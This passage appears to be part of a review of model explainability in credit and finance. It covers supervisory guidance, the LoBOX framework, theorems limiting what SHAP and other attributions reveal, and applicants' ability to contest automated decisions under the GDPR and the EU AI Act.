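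Singapore has gone further in covering new systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle start in October 2028. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions are accountable for risks from other companies' AI, and that the authority will consult again in 2027 on what further guidance on agentic AI would help. The draft guidelines, announced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), included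 explainability as one of several controls, which institutions were to scale to the risk.

Britain and the European Union had addressed the question by 2023, mostly through rules for banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles require banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and explain them to the people who use it. The European Banking Authority, in a report on machine learning in capital models, asked banks to balance performance against explainability by avoiding unnecessary complexity. European capital rules also require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive", which is a further obstacle to using AI models. Dutch supervisors note that an AI model can give a counterintuitive estimate that is more accurate than the traditional one. A bank that followed the rule strictly would have to reject the better estimate. But a counterintuitive result can also be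 the first sign of a fault like the one in the pneumonia model, so a sensible supervisor would want someone to investigate it before deciding.

### Opacity that cannot be removed

Outside finance, Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a general framework called LoBOX, short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability". It starts from a distinction between *accidental* opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as secrecy, missing documents or bad design, and *per se* opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model itself. Organisations should treat the two differently, in three stages:

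1. Reduce accidental opacity with clear documents and interfaces that people can understand.
2. Set bounds on the opacity that remains. The organisation uses tools such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals to learn what it can about the model, and states the conditions under which anyone may use it.
3. Delegate trust to institutions. Outside auditors examine the system, qualified people can override it, and those affected can challenge its decisions.

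Their example of accidental opacity is a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons, cites the rules it applied and sets up an appeal process. The algorithm is as complex as before, but applicants can now dispute its decisions.

Their example of *per se* opacity is a neural network that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Nobody can follow its reasoning. The hospital documents each diagnosis and does not let the network act alone. Engineers use explanation tools to check whether the network's behaviour is drifting, and patients can ask to speak to a human expert.

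The stages form a loop. If an audit finds a new bias, the organisation returns to the second stage and tightens the limits on use. If people lose trust because they cannot understand decisions about them, it returns to the first stage and rewrites its explanations. After a serious breach of regulations, it might suspend the third stage and resume closer control.

LoBOX resembles a bank's model risk management, with more attention to the people a model affects. A bank's procedures mainly protect the bank, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a bank's responsibilities to the customers its models affect. The right to challenge a decision is also a compensating control, because a complaint can reveal an error that the bank's tests missed.

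The weak part of LoBOX is its account of trust. Herrera and Calderón compare AI to vaccines, which people accept without knowing the biochemistry because they trust public health institutions. But those institutions deserve trust largely because trials show that vaccines work. An agency with auditors, an ethics board and an appeals office could still be using a model that performs badly, and would need outcomes analysis to find out. Herrera and Calderón also call honest opacity "an institutional achievement", which understates its drawbacks. Even in the well-run hospital, when the radiologist disagrees with the network, she has less information for judging which of them is right than she would if she could follow how it reached its answer.

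It is also hard to decide which opacity is accidental. By Herrera and Calderón's definition, the opacity of XGBoost, the black box in the credit comparisons, is *per se*, because better documentation would not remove it. Yet on the Lending Club loans, a lender could have avoided it without losing accuracy by choosing the additive model. Herrera and Calderón's strategies for the first stage cover interfaces, documents and clarity in the design, but do not specifically include comparing the black box with an interpretable model.

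### Whether controls excuse avoidable opacity

Critics of black boxes can therefore object that compensating controls make it too easy to keep one. A bank could build a complex model because its developers prefer it, add a human reviewer and a monitoring plan, and tell the supervisor that it has compensated for the lack of explainability, even though nobody has shown that it needed the complex model. OSFI's approval rule is open to this objection because it accepts either compensating controls or a justification from the people involved with the model, including those who built it.

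Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reply that, as a first step before any waiver, a supervisor could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers would have to show how much better it performs than simpler *challenger* models in several scenarios with substantially different inputs. The scenarios need to vary because a complex model's advantage on its original data may disappear when conditions change.

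This is close to Rudin's milder rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. If the complex model performs clearly better, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow it with safeguards, but Rudin would still worry that its users could not tell when it was wrong.

The credit results show how the requirement might work. On the Lending Club loans, the additive model had an AUC of 0.674 and the black box 0.669, so a developer would have no case for the black box. On the Taiwanese data, a developer could cite the black box's large lead of 0.056, but that lead was over a logistic scorecard, one of the least flexible interpretable models. A good additive model might have closed some of the gap.

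The result of the comparison depends on which interpretable model the developer picks as the challenger and how hard she works on it. A developer who wants approval for her neural network has little reason to spend weeks improving the challenger. The independent reviewer should choose the challenger, or at least be able to reject a weak one, and the bank should repeat the comparison at later reviews as interpretable methods improve.

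The comparison should also include the cost of safeguards. A complex model may need extra testing, closer monitoring, human review of its decisions, a maintained fallback and, under a stricter floor, more capital. If an additive model needs fewer of these, a small gain in accuracy may not justify the complex model's extra cost.

A bank that compared only overall accuracy and cost could still approve a model like the East African hybrid without noticing that its opacity affected people with little schooling more than others. To detect this, the reviewer would have to ask for results for each group.

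## What one explanation can establish about a model

A validator who reads that a missed payment added 0.15 to an applicant's risk will usually infer how the model would treat her if she had not missed the payment. Two small models show how much he can safely infer.

The invented credit model computed risk as $f(x_1, x_2) = 0.2 + 0.4\,x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ marks a missed payment and $x_2$ marks high debt. Suppose a second lender has the same mix of applicants and uses

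$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$$

| | Risk under $f$ | Risk under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High debt only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SHAP values for an applicant with both | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.15 |

Suppose both lenders approve loans only when the risk is below 0.25. When the missed payment drops off the applicant's record, her risk under $f$ falls to 0.2 and she gets the loan. Under $g$ it falls to 0.3 and the lender refuses her again. Either lender would have given her the same prediction and explanation, so she cannot tell from that information which result to expect.

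The explanation still narrows the possibilities. The two SHAP values add up to 0.3, so the average risk must be 0.3. They are also equal, so either fact alone carries the same risk, say $t$. The risk with neither fact is then $0.6 - 2t$, and since a risk cannot be negative, $t$ is at most 0.3. Without the missed payment, her risk would therefore be between 0 and 0.3. This range answers her question if the approval threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.25. Deriving it requires knowing how common the two facts are and that the model has only four possible inputs. An explanation of a model that takes income to the nearest pound leaves far more possibilities open.

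### The same attribution from opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects every attribution method with two common properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of reference cases, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

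A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. Someone might want to know whether risk rises or falls with income near this applicant. He sees only the attributions, and may use any rule he likes to choose between the two answers. His *specificity* is the chance of correctly answering "rising", and his *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly answering "falling", each measured on the model where his rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

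$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model with a single feature, such as income. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the average output. Two models can both output 0.6 at her income, with one model's output rising around that point and the other's falling. Adjusting each model's output at incomes far from hers can bring its average to 0.4, so income gets an attribution of 0.2 in both. The same construction works for any pair of nearby behaviours and any attribution, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

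The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some reference cases must lie outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, because a straight line that rises near the applicant rises everywhere. The theorem also does not cover $f$ and $g$, because their inputs are yes-or-no facts.

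The theorem's conclusion would hold even if SHAP and integrated gradients always agreed. This makes it more troubling than what Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to show, which is that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable.

A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect a model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to the trial's measured result. This inference can fail even for a linear model, where SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets an attribution of zero for income, even if the model gives income a large weight.

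Attributions can also mislead for very simple curved models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered formulas of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline that averages zero, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the formulas.

Models trained in practice might still behave better than the theorem allows for. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit approvals, and three of them image collections. For 20 test cases per network, they moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions had indicated the direction of the change and identified the features that the output was unusually sensitive to.

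SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables and no better on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The direction test was a little unfair to SHAP because it treated a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, a feature with a positive weight gets a positive SHAP attribution only when its value is above average, so this reading fails in about half the cases. Integrated gradients have the same problem with a baseline of average values but not with a baseline of minimum values, which may be why the minimum baseline generally did better in the experiments. A careful reader would allow for this problem, so the results probably understate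 what such a reader could learn from a simple tabular model. But people do read attributions in this naive way, and the theorem covers careful readers as well.

### Asking the model directly

A much easier way for the bank to find out what would happen without the missed payment is to change that entry and run the model again. One run returns 0.2 for $f$ and 0.3 for $g$.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. This can also take less computation than an explanation. For the tabular data, they estimated SHAP values with 500 sets of features and 100 reference cases, which can mean running the model 50,000 times to explain one prediction.

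In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) turn direct queries into an explanation. A feature's score is the probability that a person would reach the desired prediction by changing that feature alone. With the threshold at 0.25, the missed payment and high debt each score 1 under $f$ and 0 under $g$, so the two lenders would rightly give the applicant different explanations.

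Queries become expensive when the question is open-ended. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any change to a feature within a range of width $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. A model could hide such a change in a sliver of the range that every query misses, so the auditor needs a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. With that limit, a movement of size $\varepsilon$ must leave a trace over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, or half that at the edge of the range. Away from the edges, $n$ random queries find it with probability

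$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the stretch covers 40% of the range, the auditor will find it 92% of the time with five queries. But if he has to vary ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the trace may occupy only $0.4^{10}$ of the space, or about one part in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that he would need roughly 20,000 queries to find it 90% of the time. By the same formula, 20 pixels would take about 200 million queries. They also proved that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case.

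Direct queries are best for specific questions about a few features. Someone still has to choose the questions, and attributions can suggest some.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) consider a wider range of methods and ask what people learn from an explanation that they could not already infer from the prediction.

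Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models she considers possible before she sees anything, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. The prediction for case $x_0$ rules out some of them, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may rule out more:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F} : h(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{h \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(h, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

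If she considers both credit models possible, $f$ and $g$ are both still in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ after she has read the SHAP values.

Almost any explanation rules out at least one model, so Günther and colleagues require more. They draw a random sample $S$ of other cases and look at the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give on it. An explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it rules out a combination the prediction had left open:

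$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

An explanation can be perfectly faithful but completely uninformative, for example if it merely repeats the prediction. The SHAP values for the credit applicant are informative because they rule out a risk above 0.3 for someone with only high debt.

The results cover gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and *anchors*. An anchor is a rule that the case being explained meets, such as "no missed payment and income above £40,000", together with the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision.

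| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
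| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient result comes from tiny ripples. A straight line with ripples too small to see on a graph gives almost the same outputs as the line without them, but its slope at any one point can be almost anything. A limit on the slope does not rule out these ripples, so the reader also needs a limit on how quickly the slope changes.

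SHAP values draw on a much larger part of the model, so it is more surprising that they can be uninformative. They depend on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, a randomly chosen second applicant almost never shares a value with her, and a deep enough tree can give the second applicant any output without affecting her SHAP values. The problem remains even if the model is additive. SHAP then recovers exactly how much her income contributes relative to the average, but if the curve for income comes from a tree of unlimited depth, that contribution can be completely different at an income one pound higher.

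The nearest counterfactual establishes more, because every case closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision she did. But most search programs are not guaranteed to find the nearest one. Günther and colleagues plot an example from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which moving a very short distance from the counterfactual changes the decision back. An applicant who aimed for that counterfactual but ended up earning slightly more could be refused.

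Where the table lists one explanation as uninformative, any finite number of them are also uninformative, provided that any anchors do not overlap. A bank that averages thousands of SHAP values to describe its model, as the Bank of England's researchers did with mortgages, therefore gets no guarantee from the number of values alone. But this result covers only what the explanations rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very improbable, which is closer to how a validator would use them.

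### One trained model instead of every possible model

These theorems are mostly about the worst case. They show that some model in a large class would give the same explanation but behave differently, though no training procedure may produce such a model. The bank has one model, trained on real data, and can run it as often as it likes. The theorems limit what can be inferred from the explanation alone, so they matter most to the applicant, who has only the explanation.

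Some of the mathematical conditions also fit credit data poorly. The SHAP result for deep trees assumes that applicants almost never share an exact value, but thousands of borrowers have the same number of missed payments. SHAP values therefore reveal more about the model than the theorem implies.

The positive results need similar caution, because the definition does not measure how much an explanation rules out. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses a sample about as large as the maximum number of endpoints, which is over a million for a tree with 20 levels. An explanation could meet the definition and still be almost useless for the question at hand. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data.

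The applicant needs to know how much the model's output can change between nearby cases. Suppose she learns from a counterfactual that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000, where her risk would be 0.20, below the threshold of 0.25. If the bank can also guarantee that a £1,000 change in income never changes the risk by more than 0.01, then she would be approved at any income less than £5,000 away from £45,000. Without the guarantee, she knows only what would happen at exactly £45,000. She also needs to know the risk at £45,000, because a risk of 0.249 would leave her almost no margin.

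A gradient needs a guarantee about the slope. If the slope changes by no more than $\beta$ times the distance moved, then for any nearby case $y$,

$$\bigl|f(y) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot(y - x)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert y - x\rVert^2$$

Suppose the applicant's risk is 0.60 and falls by 0.08 per £10,000 of extra income at her current income. If $\beta$ is 0.04 with income measured in units of £10,000, then her risk would be between 0.50 and 0.54 if she earned £10,000 more. Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient with this kind of guarantee is informative even when the guarantee holds only near the applicant.

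Such guarantees are hard to obtain by testing because they must also hold between the tested points. Developers can build them in by limiting the depth of a tree or training a network under a cap on how fast its output changes. XGBoost's outputs change in jumps, so no such cap applies to it. But its trees compare income with a finite list of thresholds. The bank can run the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds to get the complete curve of risk against income for this applicant, with her other details held fixed.

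Günther and colleagues conjectured that useful local explanations are available for every case only if the model is already simple, and they proved one version of this for tabular data. This lends some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. But "simple" here means that the outputs do not change too abruptly, and a network with millions of weights can meet that condition and still be impossible to follow. Some opaque models may therefore still be explained reliably near a given case.

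### When the ranking changes between runs

A bank may also want to know which features matter most overall, and whether the answer will survive the next time it retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that for strongly correlated features, no ranking can have three properties at once:

- It is faithful, so it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
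- It is stable, so it stays the same when the bank retrains the model from a different random starting point.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

The proof is short. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that income has the larger attribution in some training runs and the ratio has the larger attribution in others. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for every run, which makes it unfaithful to the runs in which the ratio had the larger attribution.

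The theorem applies only if both kinds of run occur. If one feature has a clearly stronger effect, every run may rank the two the same way. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions, and reporting features as tied when the data cannot separate them. Averaging over that many models brought the rate of reversals below 1%.

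This is good advice for describing what a training procedure tends to produce, but it does not explain a particular refusal. The model that refused the applicant may have relied mainly on her income, even if the average over 25 models is a tie. The theorem does not show that the explanation of that model was wrong, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP computes the right values for each model. They inaccurately credit Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

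Rankings can also change without retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated SHAP runs on the same model and input can disagree, sometimes about the most important feature, even for confident predictions. This happens because the software estimates SHAP values from random samples. A validator should therefore treat one run as a single draw from a range of possible results. More samples narrow that range, and for tree models, a version called TreeSHAP computes the values exactly. Neither would help the applicant distinguish $f$ from $g$, because their exact SHAP values are the same.

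### What to report with an attribution

Since an attribution depends on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report with it. They offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and fill it in for a credit model:

| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features and how they are grouped | 14 columns of the credit data |
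| Baseline | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| Meaning of an unknown feature | Filled in from the baseline, regardless of the known features |
| Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Mathematical properties | Attributions sum correctly, among others |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised |
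| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The checklist would prevent several of the misunderstandings described here. A reader who knows the baseline can tell what an attribution of zero means, and one who knows about the correlation will be wary of ranking income above the debt ratio. *Infidelity* is an error score that compares the output changes implied by the attributions with those that occur when someone perturbs the input. It is the entry most likely to reveal that the same SHAP values describe one of $f$ and $g$ more accurately than the other, but it is an average over many perturbations, and the applicant cannot learn from it what would happen without her missed payment.

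The ninth item also requires at least one measure of stability, such as how much the attributions change for slightly different inputs. This comes closest to the guarantee that makes a gradient informative, but it is weaker because it covers only sampled points. Sarpong and Commey omit it from their own entry for the credit model.

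## Whether people can contest a decision with the explanation they are given

When a bank explains why it refused an application, it chooses the explanation method, settings and baseline. If the applicant disputes the refusal, the bank also has to defend it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for such disputes.

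They call a context *cooperative* when everyone involved has the same goal, as when a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A dispute over a loan is *adversarial*, because the applicant is looking for a flaw in the decision and the bank is better off if she finds none. She needs a true explanation to challenge the refusal or to do better next time. A bank that dealt with her for years would have some reason to provide one, since she might catch a false explanation and stop trusting the bank. But a loan refusal is often a single exchange, which weakens that reason.

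### The bank's choices

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's output has no unique true reason, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide the output among the features. The bank can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data that SHAP uses as a baseline. It also chooses the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations.

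The invented credit model shows how much the reference data can matter. The refused applicant has a missed payment and high debt, and her risk is 0.6.

| Applicants in the baseline | Average risk | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only those with a missed payment | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only those with high debt | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the second row, everyone in the baseline has missed a payment, so SHAP assigns no weight to her missed payment and attributes the whole difference from the baseline to her debt. All three rows are correct SHAP calculations, and a bank could defend any of them as a comparison with relevant people, but the applicant sees only one.

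Bordt and colleagues got a similar result with artificial data on two groups of people. When they changed the baseline from one group to everyone, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other. They also ran experiments on standard datasets:

- Four methods explained the same model's prediction for the same person in a dataset on income. One version of SHAP gave a large contribution to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
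- In a German credit dataset with 20 features, every person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. In a test on one typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.
- Linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
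- The SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Most of these are single examples, so they show that explanations can diverge but not how often. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement more systematically at about the same time, using six methods on four benchmarks. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, who often encountered such disagreements in their work. According to *XALIGN* (2026), the data scientists lacked a streamlined way to make sense of them.

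Newer studies look at how explanations change when the model does. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining alone can reorder the features in an explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and traces the remaining disagreement between their explanations to the type of model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the method and the model together. If so, a bank cannot defend its choice of method by how well that method worked on someone else's model.

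Sarpong and Commey reply that much of the disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities. They would call a disagreement real only after checking that both methods explain the same output, group the features in the same way, use the same baseline and treat unknown features alike, and that approximation error is not the cause. Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply and say their point is that the methods measure different things. Both are right, because the methods may all be working properly and the applicant still gets whichever quantity the bank decided to report.

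A provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but even a provider acting in good faith has considerable influence over which explanation it gives, through ordinary choices. This influence has limits, since none of the three baselines could yield an explanation that cites the applicant's postcode, which the model does not use. A regulator could also narrow the choice by prescribing a method and a baseline, though the bank would still choose the model.

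### Recourse and contestation

A loan applicant seeks *recourse* when she takes the refusal as given and asks what she could change to get the loan next time. If she thinks the bank should have approved her this time, she wants to *contest* the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that research on explanations has mostly served recourse.

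They judge a refusal by the bank's own standards. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance for someone with the applicant's features $x$, and let $\hat p(\tilde x)$ be the model's estimate from the features on file, $\tilde x$, which may contain errors. The refusal was wrong, given her features, if

$$\hat p(\tilde x) \le \tau < p(x)$$

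Even a refusal that was right in this sense may have turned away someone who would have repaid, because some applicants who are unlikely to repay still do.

Freiesleben and colleagues then ask whether an explanation, combined with common sense, can show that a refusal was wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. If she is right that this makes no sense, and LIME's line fits the model closely enough, the model is wrong somewhere near her case. But the error might only affect people who ask for £1,000 more, so her refusal could still be correct.

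Counterfactuals have the same weakness. An applicant might learn that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan. If people that similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval. Sometimes both are right, as when the bank refuses a 17-year-old and would approve an 18-year-old. Anchors, rules that describe when a decision stays the same, share this weakness. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that each of these combinations can establish an error somewhere in the neighbourhood, and most models have one.

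Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, asking only for information good enough to trigger a review. A counterfactual can meet that standard. For example, a job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white has strong grounds for a complaint, whether or not the model was right about his ability. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave discrimination aside and consider only whether the prediction was correct.

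However, he is unlikely to receive that counterfactual, because recourse calls for features he can change, such as his work experience, while a discrimination claim usually concerns features he cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. He may also need counterfactuals that change several features at once. For example, a model might still reject a Black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. If $k$ protected features each have one alternative value, there are $2^k - 1$ combinations of changes to check, which is 3 for two features and 31 for five.

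Other errors are easier to find without a counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debt is too high for her income. If the bank tells her the ratio she would have needed, she can see that hers is already lower and the record must be wrong, but she can't detect the error if the bank tells her only that a larger deposit would have been enough. Letting her check the record would reveal the error whichever counterfactual the bank gives.

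### What applicants could receive instead

Freiesleben and colleagues would have the decision maker provide three other kinds of evidence or opportunity.

First, she should learn whether equally well-supported models disagree about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices that are equally reasonable, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. In general, the chance that the process produces a model that is wrong about her is at least

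$$\min\{\Pr(\text{approve}),\ \Pr(\text{refuse})\}$$

This assumes that her data are accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues think such a split can justify reversing a refusal, but the bound is too weak for that because it describes the process, not the particular refusal. If the refusal was correct, the 30 wrong models are the ones that approved her, and the bank's own model made no mistake. The split is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it does not show what the decision should be.

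Second, the bank should show her the data it used and let her run the model with corrected values. This is the strongest of the three proposals because, if the correct data would have led to an approval, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.

Third, she should be able to submit evidence the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating could submit earlier drafts. The school probably has no model that takes drafts into account, so a person has to decide how much they matter.

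Huang and Grote also want to let people query the model a limited number of times, to see whether changes they choose themselves would alter the decision. Their example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose applications for service jobs failed after personality tests. He could ask whether a better test score would have got him an interview. He might not have suspected the test, so Huang and Grote would give people a case worker who knows what to ask. They would also provide a *model card*, a short document on how a model performs and how its developers designed it.

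These proposals let the applicant rather than the bank choose the question. But too many queries could reveal other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model, and well-informed applicants could learn to game it. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this risk is acceptable. They also do not say who would employ the case workers, and one employed by the bank would also have a conflict of interest.

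### What the law requires

A right to an explanation can require that the explanation be faithful to the model, that the recipient can understand it, or both. An explanation can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a letter that a language model wrote to a refused applicant in the German credit data. The letter says the main problem was the 48-month term she asked for, since approved applicants averaged about 18 months. The letter is clear, and the paper rates it "fully faithful" because it matches the SHAP values. But models that behave differently can share the same SHAP values, so the letter does not show that a shorter loan would have been approved.

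The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, how it had reached that result. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

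The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible, even when the model is complex. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

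The Court said that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, but it leaves open who decides which change to report. The Court also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest automated decisions. Huang and Grote's objections give a lawyer grounds to argue that one convenient counterfactual does not serve that purpose.

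CK's ability to check the explanation is more limited. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company's account was accurate. The Court of Justice did not make this a general requirement. If a company claims information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

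Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports much of what they propose, including queries and the right to submit further evidence. The Court has not endorsed this reading. The right to contest covers decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court interpreted "decision" broadly in an earlier case on credit scores.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations must plainly be intelligible. They must presumably be faithful too, since a false account would hardly be meaningful, but Article 86 has no phrase as explicit as "actually applied". It applies only where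 EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

Under the original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 but did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right is formally in force. However, the postponement covers the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before 2 December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service by that date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but a private lender's credit model could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it is not significantly redesigned.

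American law has more specific rules for credit. A lender that turns someone down must state the "principal reasons". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary on these rules requires the reasons for a credit scoring system's decision to "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The rules are strict about faithfulness partly because a lender could otherwise hide discrimination behind a harmless reason. They are less strict about intelligibility, since the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

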